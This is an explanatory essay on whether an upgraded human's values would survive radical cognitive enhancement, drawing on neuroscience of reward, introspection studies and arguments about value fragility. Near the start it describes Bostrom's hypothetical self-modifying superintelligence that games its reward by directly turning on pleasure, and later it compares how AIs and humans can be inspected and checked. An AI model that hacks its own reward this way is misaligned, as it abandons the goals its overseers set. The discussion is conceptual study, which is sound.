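# Would human motivations survive radical cognitive enhancement?

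## What is the worry about upgraded minds?

Cognitive enhancement is any change to a brain or mind that makes it better at thinking, learning or solving problems. Coffee is a weak example. Stronger ones, most of them still hypothetical, include drugs that improve memory, implants that speed up communication between parts of the brain, edits to the genome, and computer copies of brains. Radical enhancement would raise these abilities far beyond the range found in humans so far. Some people hope for it because they think humanity faces problems too hard for anyone now alive, such as building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safely, and because they expect enhanced people to still want roughly what people want now. The worry is that this expectation may be wrong. Nobody understands human motivation well enough to say what an upgrade would have to leave unchanged to preserve it, or to test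 whether an upgrade had preserved it.

Suppose Maria, a skilled hospital doctor known for her kindness, starts taking a drug at forty that improves her memory. Some years later, surgeons fit implants that carry signals between regions of her brain faster than her own nerve fibres do. Doctors then edit the genes in her brain cells, and finally technicians scan her brain into a computer, where the copy runs many times faster and engineers keep adding to it. After each of the early steps, she seems the same to friends who talk with her, and she says she feels like herself. By the end she is far more intelligent than anyone alive, and governments act on her advice because nobody else can follow the problems. Does she still care about what she cared about at forty? Her friends' impression is now weak evidence, because they can no longer follow her reasoning. Her own word is also less reliable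 than it was, because the upgrades changed the mind she judges with.

Maria's motivation system is the set of parts and processes in her mind that make some outcomes attract her and others repel her. Her values are what she cares about for its own sake, including what she endorses on reflection. Her upgrades are all forms of self-modification, which is change that a mind makes, or chooses to have made, to its own workings. The last upgrade produces a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Her friends fear value drift, a change in values over time that the earlier self did not intend or would not have approved. Alignment is the problem of making a powerful mind pursue goals that people would endorse. The term is usually used about AI, but it also applies to Maria because she has a powerful mind by the end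 of her upgrades.

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg treat an enhancement as an ordered pair (α, A), where α is an intervention, such as giving a drug, and A is the trait it aims to improve, such as memory. The worry is that α may also change traits that A doesn't include. For example, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), by a writer who goes by TsviBT and favours enhancement, counts memory, speed, creativity and good judgement as intelligence, but not kindness, agreeableness or conscientiousness. In practice, it uses intelligence to mean IQ, because IQ is easy to measure. An upgrade could raise someone's IQ exactly as intended without settling whether the person's kindness would survive.

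### Where the worry came from

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised an early version of this worry in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that a mind living indefinitely would have to keep growing, and asked what "fellow-feeling" it could still have for the person it started as once it had become vast. He also feared the reverse, that amplified humans would keep too much of themselves. He thought evolution had taught people to treat competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might turn out more benign.

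Four years later, in a short post to an internet mailing list titled *Superintelligences' motivation*, Bostrom (1997) imagined a superintelligence that fully understood its own machinery and could rewire any of it. He called such a system "autopotent". Suppose its makers try to motivate it with pleasure and pain, and promise it a reward for solving a hard physics problem. If the reward is what it ultimately wants, it can get it much faster by turning on the pleasure directly, at maximum strength, for as long as it likes. It could even put itself into exactly the state it would have reached by solving the problem. Bostrom concluded that no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist. An agent whose final goal lies outside itself does not face this difficulty. If it wants the physics problem solved, feeling pleased or falsely believing the problem solved would not achieve its goal.

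The post was about superintelligences in general, but two of its points bear on people. Bostrom warned against assuming that the laws of human psychology and motivation would carry over to such minds. He also pointed out that technologies for altering one's own desires, of which psychoactive drugs are a crude beginning, would give control to second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. With good enough technology, a person who wishes she enjoyed exercise could make herself enjoy it, which she mostly can't do now. Pleasure and pain at least partly drive human behavior, and people have never been able to adjust them freely. It is hard to say how much of ordinary human motivation depends on that limit.

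Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, applied the question to humans in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008; draft, Yudkowsky 2006). Part of the chapter answers people who would rather upgrade humans than build AI. Much of his answer is about the order in which technologies arrive. He argues that anyone able to scan and improve a brain would already know enough to build an AI. He also argues that upgrading a brain could drive a person mad, a point he developed in a later essay, "Growing Up is Hard". Natural selection did not design the brain to be modified, its parts work only within narrow limits, and a mere shift in the balance of neurotransmitters can bring on schizophrenia. The further an upgrade goes beyond those limits, the greater the danger of madness, and a mad person much cleverer than any human would be a global risk. Yudkowsky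 grants, however, that a nice human starts out with all the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to supply, and he does not claim strong confidence that AI is safer.

Madness would at least tend to show. The harder case is a Maria who stays perfectly lucid and wants something else.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, the worry runs as follows.

1. People know human motives by introspection and empathy, and nobody has a worked-out theory of them.
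2. They formed that knowledge on unmodified brains.
3. Radical upgrades alter parts of the brain on which motives depend.
4. So nobody can predict whether a person's motives will survive such upgrades, or check afterwards whether they did.
5. So nobody is entitled to presume that a radically enhanced human has recognisably human goals.

The opening claim is an empirical one about the state of a science. Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary reason why people can predict each other well without a theory. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and each gene occurs in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 has the whole set. Complex adaptations can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly everybody carries the necessary genes, so humans share one basic mental design. A person can predict a neighbour by imagining herself in the neighbour's place and seeing how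 her own brain responds, without knowing how either brain works. No written theory yet matches this skill. Muehlhauser and Helm, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the psychology of motivation, moral psychology and neuroeconomics, and found support for the view that human values are complex and difficult to specify.

The claim that people learned all this from unmodified brains is also empirical, and hardly anyone would dispute it, since no radically enhanced human has ever lived. Its implications are less obvious. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* compares people to chimpanzees, who cannot grasp human ambitions or philosophy; people may be just as unable to form a realistic picture of what a radically enhanced human would care about. Worse, they might not notice. Yudkowsky recounts an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, in which people who firmly believed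 that God can attend to many things at once retold stories about God as if he dealt with one thing at a time. Another group did the same, somewhat less strongly, with a fictional supercomputer. Empathy seems to keep producing answers even when the other mind is no longer similar enough for them to be reliable, so Maria's friends could feel that they understood her long after they had stopped.

The worry depends mostly on the claim that upgrades would affect the parts of the mind that motives depend on. This claim is also empirical, and whether it is true probably varies with the method and the size of the change. If thinking and wanting used separate machinery, an upgrade could improve thinking without changing wanting. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, TsviBT considers brain emulation the method with the most potential for value drift. The structures beneath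 the cortex are especially important for values, but their physiology is more varied, so modelling them accurately would take much more scientific work. An emulation might therefore reproduce a person's reasoning well but their affections badly.

Inferring from this that "nobody can predict or check" requires a further premise, that prediction needs either a theory or a record of similar cases. That premise seems right, but people could build up a record by making small changes and watching what happens. Its value would depend on how well they could observe the effects. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), an essay on breeding or editing humans for very high intelligence, argues that people are much harder to check than AIs. Developers can read a good deal of an AI's reasoning, return it to an earlier state, and run copies of it under different conditions,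 none of which is possible with people. The essay adds that human brains are "vastly more 'black box'" than the AIs, that clever humans are good at deceiving, and that an experiment on an embryo's genome takes about twenty years to produce results. An emulated Maria would be an exception, since engineers could pause her, copy her and inspect every part of her. Emulation seems the method most likely to disturb her values, but it would also allow the closest inspection. Even so, the engineers would need the missing theory to know which of billions of changes mattered.

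The last step is conceptual, and more modest than it may look. The conclusion is only that we can no longer presume Maria's goals will be recognizably human, which leaves open whether they will in fact be alien.

### Would intelligence bring good values with it?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that in principle more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A mind could have any degree of that skill and use it to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis therefore counts against another reason for keeping the presumption, which is that a mind that understands more might also see more clearly what is worth wanting. If that were so, Maria would become better as she became cleverer, whatever else the upgrades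 changed in her.

Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis would hold even if Hume were wrong, as long as a sufficiently strong standing desire could override whatever motivation beliefs supply. It would also hold if there were objective moral facts that moved everyone who fully grasped them, because a superb planner might lack the faculty for grasping them. Bostrom allows minor exceptions. A very dim mind could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

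The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom framed it for artificial agents, which may begin with any goals at all. Maria begins with human goals, so the thesis doesn't show that she will probably end up counting sand. It does remove one reason for confidence, because her intelligence will not by itself repair her values if something else damages them. Any confidence has to come from the human motives she started with. Bostrom calls this "predictability through inheritance" and gives it some weight, since an emulation might keep some of its human template's motives even after enhancement to superintelligence. He adds that those motives could easily become corrupted during the upload, in later operation or in the enhancement itself.

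### People already change

There is good reason to doubt that this worry is serious. People change enormously in the ordinary course of life and usually remain recognisably themselves, though nobody checks the process against a theory. If the lack of a theory were enough to destroy trust, we couldn't trust ordinary adults either. Bostrom's own example of such a change is someone who decides to have a child without much liking children, and correctly predicts that she will come to love this one for its own sake. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares collect other examples in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People have gone within one lifetime from indifference about slavery to thinking that it matters. Some adults trace their whole outlook to a single thought they had one day at the age of five,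 six or seven, and doubt that it would have come to them otherwise.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who recommend enhancement, write in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that humans come "pre-aligned", and that researchers a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* offers a different defence, that people can steer how their motivations drift because they can see their own inner workings.

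The appeal to introspection is the weaker of the two. An upgrade might alter introspection itself, so Maria might be judging the change with a faculty that had changed. The appeal to ordinary change is better, but growing up differs from an upgrade in important ways. Billions of people have gone through childhood, so we know how it tends to turn out. Children also develop several capacities together. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives the example of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would do little harm with an adult's self-control as well, but the result would be disastrous without it. Ordinary change also happens within physical and social constraints that are roughly the same for everyone. Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes what might follow if technology loosened those constraints. People would feel tempted to shed traits they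 no longer needed, and those who refused might lose out to those who did not, as full-length strands of RNA once lost out in the laboratory to a stripped-down mutant known as Spiegelman's monster.

The worry depends heavily on how large the enhancement is. A gain of 30 to 50 IQ points would make an average person about as clever as some people already are, and we can observe how those people behave. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* aims for seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. With about eight billion people alive, there is probably no one at that level to observe. TsviBT would stop there, because changing the process that creates humans carries many risks and going further would add to them needlessly. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* describes plans that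 reach IQs of 300 or more. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their enhanced researchers would not have to keep their minds intact while becoming vast superintelligences. Maria would have to do so by the end of her upgrades.

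## How well do we understand what moves people?

Neuroscientists have worked out parts of a theory of human motives. They have an equation for how a brain learns from reward, and it predicts the firing of single cells. They can distinguish wanting something from enjoying it, and they can make a well-fed mouse eat by shining light on particular neurons. But the more social a motive is, the less they know about it, and they know least about the motives people would most want to preserve in Maria, such as her kindness.

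### Learning from surprise

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons in the midbrain release across much of the brain. Wolfram Schultz recorded from these neurons while monkeys received squirts of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once a monkey had learned that a light came on just before the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead and hardly responded to the juice. If no juice followed, their firing dropped below its resting rate at about the time the juice was due.

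Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explained this pattern with an algorithm from computer science. On their account the neurons signal a reward prediction error, δ, which is the gap between what the animal got and what it expected:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward at this moment, V is the total future reward the animal expects from a situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. After each step the brain adds a fraction of δ to its estimate V(now). Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the fraction is a tenth. On the first trial the monkey expects nothing, so the error at the juice is 1 and the value of the light rises to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19. After many trials the value of the light is nearly 1, and the juice produces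 almost no error. If the juice doesn't come, the error is about −1. The light itself produces an error of about +1 because the monkey can't predict when it will appear.

This is probably the best theory anyone has of any part of motivation, but it takes r as given. The equation describes how an animal comes to value a light that predicts juice, but not why juice is rewarding. Someone could know the equation and still not know whether a stranger's pain counts as bad for Maria.

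In some animals, the brain needs complex machinery to compute r. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes young songbirds that memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond to whether each note was closer to the remembered song or further from it, and the error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. The reward therefore depends on both the bird's memory and its company. Even fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different features of the fly's condition.

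### Wanting, liking and habit

Wanting something and enjoying it can change separately, although people tend to assume that they want things because they enjoy them. *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) describes rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without a feeding tube. Yet when the experimenters put sugar water on their tongues, they licked their lips as much as normal rats, an expression of pleasure that human babies share. They still liked food but had stopped wanting it. Conversely, mice with a mutation that raises their dopamine by about 70 percent work harder for sweet food without showing any more sign of enjoying it.

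The brain seems to produce pleasure separately from desire. Muehlhauser and Helm report an emerging view that no sensation is pleasant in itself, and that small "hedonic hotspots" in the ventral pallidum and elsewhere add the pleasure. So after an upgrade, Maria might still want to practice medicine but no longer enjoy it, or the reverse.

In 2013 Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, reported a result that the simple equation fails to predict. They trained rats to expect a squirt of disgustingly salty water whenever a metal lever appeared, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. Then they gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran up and nibbled it, although the water had tasted horrible every time they had tried it. An animal relying only on stored values would have kept away until it had tasted the salt again. The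 rats' brains must have recalculated the lever's value from the state of their bodies, and nobody fully understands how.

Neuroscientists usually distinguish at least three systems that assign values to actions. The Pavlovian system links certain events to inborn responses, such as approaching food. The habitual system stores the value of an action from past results, while the goal-directed system works out what the action will lead to and how good that would be now. Pavlovian responses can persist even when they fail. In 1986, Wayne Hershberger tested chicks with a food cup that moved in the same direction as they did but twice as fast, so they could reach it only by running away from it. The chicks kept chasing the cup and hardly learned to do otherwise.

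In the early 1980s, the psychologist Christopher Adams ran an experiment to tell habits from goals. He trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets elsewhere. Rats that had pressed only a hundred times pressed less afterwards, but those that had pressed five hundred times kept pressing, although they no longer wanted the sugar.

All three systems can produce the same act. Maria may sit down beside a crying patient because distress draws her in, because she has done it for fifteen years, or because she thinks it will help. An observer could tell which only if an upgrade changed one system and left the others alone.

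### Where the rewards come from

Much of what determines r lies in the hypothalamus and brainstem, small regions deep in the brain that also control breathing, temperature and sleep. Hunger is the best-understood case. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain for AI safety, describes some of the wiring in *Re SMTM: negative feedback on negative feedback* (2025). A hormone from an empty stomach makes one group of hypothalamic neurons more active, while hormones from a full gut and from fat cells make them less active. Among other places, these neurons send signals to parts of the brainstem that affect pain tolerance. An engineer trying to preserve someone's hunger through cognitive enhancement would at least know to start with this circuit.

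Researchers are beginning to understand social motives using the same methods. Liu, Dulac and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, looked for a need for company that works like hunger. Most earlier researchers had studied what makes company rewarding. Liu explained in Harvard Gazette's *Is social connection a basic need like food, water* (2025) that to find hunger neurons, researchers should study an animal deprived of food, not one that is eating. So the team isolated mice and looked for neurons that became active. They found one group that drives the search for company and another that becomes active on reunion and signals that the mouse has had enough. According to The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, the first group starts firing soon after a mouse is left alone and stops when the mouse rejoins the others.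 The mice relied on touch to sense that others were there.

This is real progress, though the team studied only females, because mating and aggression complicate male behavior. A need for company is also different from compassion, since a mouse can crave another mouse's touch without caring how that mouse feels. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest thinking of human values as a mammalian inheritance that human cognition and thousands of years of culture have reworked. If they are right, experiments on mice can help explain only the inherited part.

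Much also remains to be mapped. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review the first atlases of every cell type in the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum hold most of the neurons but relatively few types, while deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. The review explains this by dividing the brain into a "learning subsystem", which grows by adding copies of general-purpose circuits, and a "steering subsystem", which needs a special circuit for each inborn drive and reflex. It counts compassion and curiosity among those drives, but the rodent experiments it cites, in which stimulating particular cells produces a drive, concern thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea and the feeling of isolation. The atlases suggest that a great deal of specific wiring evolved in these deep regions, but they do not show what most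 of it does.

### How might a brain produce compassion?

Byrnes had earlier described the brain in the same two parts. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, revised as a preprint in May 2026), he proposes how the steering part could make someone care about another person. This is hard to explain because a newborn's cortex contains no concepts. Each brain learns them and stores them in its own way, so the genes cannot specify which pattern of activity will one day mean "my friend Ahmed is miserable". Yet that thought feels bad as soon as it occurs, so something must connect a learned thought to an inborn reaction. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem.

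Fear of spiders illustrates the first part of Byrnes's solution. Circuits in the brainstem respond to crude patterns, such as something small and skittering, and set off alarm. Other circuits, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, learn which thoughts tend to come just before the alarm, and eventually those thoughts can set it off on their own. That is why people shudder when told there is a spider behind them. Byrnes proposes that faces, voices and ways of walking similarly trigger an inborn signal that amounts to "this is a person", and that thinking of someone comes to trigger it too.

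Compassion also requires the brain to register what the other person feels. Byrnes suggests that the person signal briefly cuts attention to one's own bodily feelings, for a fraction of a second. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is then one that it associates with the other person. Circuits that have learned to read one's own feelings now read this one, and pass it to the steering subsystem in a form it can use. The result, in rough form, is a reward of

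r ≈ a × f × p

where p is the pleasure (positive) or displeasure (negative) the other person seems to feel, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how much seems to be at stake in dealing with that person. A friend's pain makes r negative, so it hurts and one wants to stop it. With an enemy the sign flips, and the same circuit produces spite.

Byrnes thinks this circuit also explains much of the desire for status. It responds most strongly when someone looks us in the eye or calls our name, and that person is usually thinking about us at the time. So we learn to want others to feel good about *us*. If he is right, an engineer who weakened the circuit to make Maria less vain would probably make her less kind as well.

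Keeping the circuit intact would not guarantee that she stayed kind, either. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, points out that if another person's suffering feels bad, we can feel better by looking away, by seeing the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or by deciding that they are doing fine. He thinks people often help anyway partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate and imagine others admiring them for it.

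Byrnes is most confident in the division of the brain and the learned triggers, somewhat less in the account of brief empathy, and least in the compassion circuit, which he calls speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where the friend-or-enemy neurons are, and he attributes their settings mostly to other instincts that he has not worked out. He used to think people crave the approval of those they admire, but now thinks they crave the approval of anyone whose opinion seems to matter a great deal, such as a boss. A reader of *Social drives 2* (2025) objected that a wish for approval might keep people enforcing a norm but could hardly have made them start. A more basic disagreement is about how much is inborn. On a rival view, children need only a few simple drives, such as curiosity and the urge to gain control over their surroundings, and some inborn capacity for empathy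 to learn the rest, including status-seeking.

Byrnes is no more confident in his most recent work on the subject, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published in July 2026. He writes that nobody has a comprehensive nuts-and-bolts model of human emotions and that he does not know how to get one soon. A complete wiring diagram of a human brain might be enough, if people did the enormous amount of work needed to interpret it. Nobody has a detailed account of how genes lead to different adult dispositions either, and he plans to study that next. Marblestone, who has worked with Byrnes and finds the framework convincing, still calls it "far from validated in its details". He thinks testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

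So it is worth setting what Maria's friends could say about her compassion beside what somebody would need to know to preserve it.

| What anyone can say | What an engineer would need to know |
|---|---|
| It upsets her to see a patient in pain. | Which cells turn her perception of the patient into a bad feeling, and what else affects them |
| She cares more about some people than others. | How her brain sorts people into friends and enemies, and what would change the sorting |
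| She can feel for people she has only read about. | How a reaction to faces and voices came to extend to words, and whether it would survive a change in how she thinks |
| She helps when others look away. | How much pity, pride and habit each contribute, and what happens if one of them grows |

The left-hand column is true, and it is enough for choosing a doctor or a friend. Scientists could fill in a fair amount of the right-hand column for hunger, but for compassion they have one detailed hypothesis and little direct evidence about the cells involved.

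### Can people tell by looking inward?

There is good evidence that people are worse at knowing what they care about than they think, so Maria might be wrong if she replied that she already knows and doesn't need a theory. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a shop stall where 52 people judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent of the choices, so position made a large difference. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everybody denied that it had affected them when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked to explain themselves often do not observe the cause at all and instead give a plausible explanation, much as an onlooker would.

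In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 percent even when the researchers counted every later hint of suspicion. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One said they liked the woman's earrings, though the woman they had chosen wore none.

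In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried a similar trick with moral opinions, where people have more at stake and might know themselves far better than when they choose between stockings or strangers' faces. They gave 160 people a questionnaire and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. Asked to explain their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. This shows that a sincere, well-argued account of one's values can be wrong without feeling wrong, though it doesn't show that people have no settled values. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, adds that people rely on most of their values without being aware of them, in which case an upgraded Maria could lose some without noticing.

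In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes, a specialist in human motivation, argues with himself about why he is unusually scrupulous about honesty. When he feels tempted to lie, he pictures somebody catching him and feels ashamed, which suggests that fear of exposure keeps him honest. But he also dislikes lying to people who wouldn't mind, and he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he is right. So he decides that his main motive is pride in being an honest person. In ordinary life the two motives lead to nearly the same behaviour, but they would lead to different behaviour in someone so clever that nobody could ever catch her.

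### Predicting others with one's own brain

Yudkowsky's idea that people predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place is what philosophers call the simulation theory of mind-reading. Some brain imaging fits this theory. In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned sixteen women while either they or their partners received a painful shock to the hand. Some regions that deal with the unpleasantness of pain responded in both cases, but those that register where and how strongly it hurts responded only to the woman's own shock. This overlap doesn't prove simulation, since a single region can do several jobs. Simulation also can't fully explain how people predict each other, because they also use general knowledge about what others tend to do.

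Imagining oneself in another person's place is accurate to the extent that the two brains are alike. Someone who looks away only when bored or hiding something will tend to see boredom or dishonesty in an autistic person who looks away. On Byrnes's account, many autistic people avoid eye contact because it arouses them so strongly that they find it overwhelming. If so, an observer who sees boredom has mistaken a strong reaction for a weak one, and imagining harder would only make the wrong answer more vivid. Byrnes also notes in *Social drives 1* that sympathy can lead people to want for others what they would like themselves.

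Both brains in that example are human and, on his account, differ mostly in the strength of a few reactions. After several upgrades, Maria's brain might differ in ways no human brain has before. If her friends imagined themselves in her position, they would learn what *they* would do with her knowledge and opportunities, but they couldn't work out how much to correct that answer.

### Does the missing theory matter?

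Everyday psychology works very well without any of this science. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), the philosopher Jerry Fodor gives the example of a stranger who phones from Arizona and invites him to lecture next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says he will be on the three o'clock flight. From those few words, both of them can predict where he will be on Tuesday afternoon better than any neuroscientist could from a scan of his brain. People rely on this kind of knowledge when they hire, marry and elect one another, and if it is good enough for that, perhaps it would be good enough for Maria too.

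It would probably be enough for the memory drug. Her friends have known her for years, most of her brain is unchanged, and they would have a fair chance of noticing if she became colder. But Fodor's prediction works because he has said what he intends to do and has ordinary reasons to do it. It doesn't depend on why he values lecturing or what would make him stop.

Everyday psychology can also fail badly when the brains are ordinary and only the situation is strange. Before Stanley Milgram published his obedience experiment in 1963, he described it to fourteen psychology students and asked how many people would obey an experimenter's instructions to keep shocking a stranger up to the highest level, 450 volts. Their average guess was 1.2 percent. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65 percent) did so. The shocks were fake, and critics have argued that many participants suspected this, so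 the true gap may be smaller. Still, the students were wrong about most of the participants, even though they had the same kind of brain and a full description of the experiment.

An emulated Maria would have a strange brain and be in a strange situation. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes says his biggest worry about giving human social instincts to an AI is that they may have good effects only in a mind that runs at human speed, lives among other people and has no overwhelming power over them. He was writing about machines, but a copy of Maria that thinks thousands of times faster than her friends, and that governments depend on, would meet none of these conditions. Nearly everything people know about predicting one another comes from minds living under those conditions.

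## Can a person's values be written down or inferred from behaviour?

Enhancing people is attractive partly because nobody has to write their values down first. *Superintelligence 14*, which the researcher Katja Grace wrote in 2014 for an online reading group, summarises Bostrom's list of ways to give a powerful mind good motives. The list includes direct specification, in which designers work out what people value and code it in, and augmentation, in which they start with a creature that already has good motives and make it smarter. Maria's upgrades are augmentation, so her engineers could skip the coding. But they would still need a description of her values to check that an upgrade hadn't changed them.

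### Writing the values down

Muehlhauser and Helm test moral theories by imagining a genie that has unlimited power and takes every instruction literally. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel any, each reliving the same ecstatic moment forever. If told to minimise human suffering, it kills everybody painlessly. If told to satisfy people's desires, its easiest method may be to rewire people so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground. People do care about pleasure, relief from suffering and getting what they want, but Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people also care about other things, and that nobody has yet found a theory that covers the rest.

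Yudkowsky claims that human values are complex, meaning that no short formula generates them. Arbital's *Complexity of value* illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. The list would not fit into a page of code, because a programmer would have to distinguish real friendship from things that merely resemble it, and do the same for every other item. The article concedes that nobody can prove that values are complex without first settling what makes anything valuable.

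The other claim is that values are fragile, so a description that leaves out one important part may be nearly worthless. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth", and he returned to the subject in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). His best-known example is a powerful mind that has every human value except boredom, the wish not to repeat the same experience. It could find the best moment anyone can have and fill the galaxies with people reliving it again and again.

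A gap in a description of Maria's values could be just as hard to spot. Suppose her engineers write that she wants her patients to live long and feel no pain, and adjust the emulation until it pursues both goals perfectly. They forget that she also wants patients to make their own decisions. The description would still have fitted nearly everything she did at forty, because she rarely had the power to overrule a patient then.

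The evidence that human values are complex is fairly good, but Yudkowsky and others have mostly relied on thought experiments to argue that they are fragile. Grace pointed out in 2014 that only a few people had tried and failed to specify values, and that they had spent very little time on it. She asked what a thousand researchers might manage in a decade. In *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), she suggested that the usual examples are misleading because in them someone describes values in words. She compared forgetting to mention that consciousness is good to forgetting to mention nostrils when describing a face. A program that has learned from photographs also makes mistakes, but it draws things that most people would accept as faces.

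The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), calls the arguments for fragility "fairly under-developed", though he is willing to grant the claim for a mind that pursues long-term goals with extreme force. He notes that the standard reasoning would also apply between any two humans, and even to one person at two different ages. The reasoning may therefore prove too much, or it may be right, in which case giving unlimited power to anyone else would be a disaster even if their brain were ordinary.

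Carlsmith also thinks it matters how a mind uses its values. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest act available. Someone with a slightly odd idea of honesty could do the same without much harm. So an incomplete description of Maria's values might be good enough while she gives advice that others can reject, but it would be much more dangerous if she were reshaping the world and nobody could stop her.

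### Inferring values from behaviour

The engineers could instead have a computer infer Maria's values from what she does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the computer searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the computer observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. This is useful because a reward function can carry over to new situations. Knowing what Maria wanted when she worked on a hospital ward might show what she would do as an adviser to governments, which a record of her actions on the ward doesn't.

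To get from behaviour to reward, the computer needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. A common one is that they are rational apart from random slips, and choose each option with a probability proportional to e^V, where V is its value to them. Muehlhauser and Helm mention a woman who wants cake but wishes she didn't. Suppose Maria is like her, and eats cake in the hospital canteen on nine evenings out of ten. The computer then solves

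e^V(cake) / e^V(no cake) = 9

and concludes that cake is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than going without. It treats the one evening she abstained as the slip. If she is weak-willed, though, the slips were the other nine evenings, and the more often she gives in, the more the computer will think she values cake.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how rational a person is. They describe the person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness. The behaviour itself is a policy, π, which lists what the person would do in every situation. So

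p(R) = π

and the observer sees only π. Suppose Maria eats the cake in the evening and says the next morning that she regrets it. At least three combinations of planner and reward fit.

A person who eats cake and then complains about it might be rational. She may enjoy complaining, so that eating the cake and complaining about it each have a value of 1 to her, and she does both for that reason.

She might be weak-willed. Eating the cake gives her 1 unit of benefit tonight and 3 units of harm tomorrow, but in the evening she gives tomorrow's harm only a quarter of its proper weight. The cake then seems to be worth 1 − ¾ = ¼, so she eats it. By morning she feels the full harm and means what she says.

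Or she might be anti-rational. Eating and complaining are each worth −1 to her, and she always picks the option she likes least. This explanation is absurd, but it fits her behaviour exactly as well as the others.

| Reading of Maria | What she wants | How she chooses | What she would do if an upgrade made her choose perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Cake, and a good complaint afterwards | Picks the best option | Go on eating cake |
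| Weak-willed | On balance, to skip the cake | Gives tomorrow too little weight | Stop eating cake |
| Perverse | The opposite of everything she seems to pursue | Picks the worst option | Stop eating cake, and stop treating patients |

In these terms, an upgrade that improves Maria's thinking changes p. All three readings fit everything she does at forty, but they predict different behaviour with a better planner. If she gave up cake after getting the implants, her friends couldn't tell whether her values had changed or she had finally managed to act on them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this problem with physics, where a theory that always made the same predictions as general relativity would be just as useful for prediction. The choice between readings of Maria matters even before any upgrade, because a friend who thinks she is rational would buy her cake, while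 one who thinks she is weak-willed would hide it.

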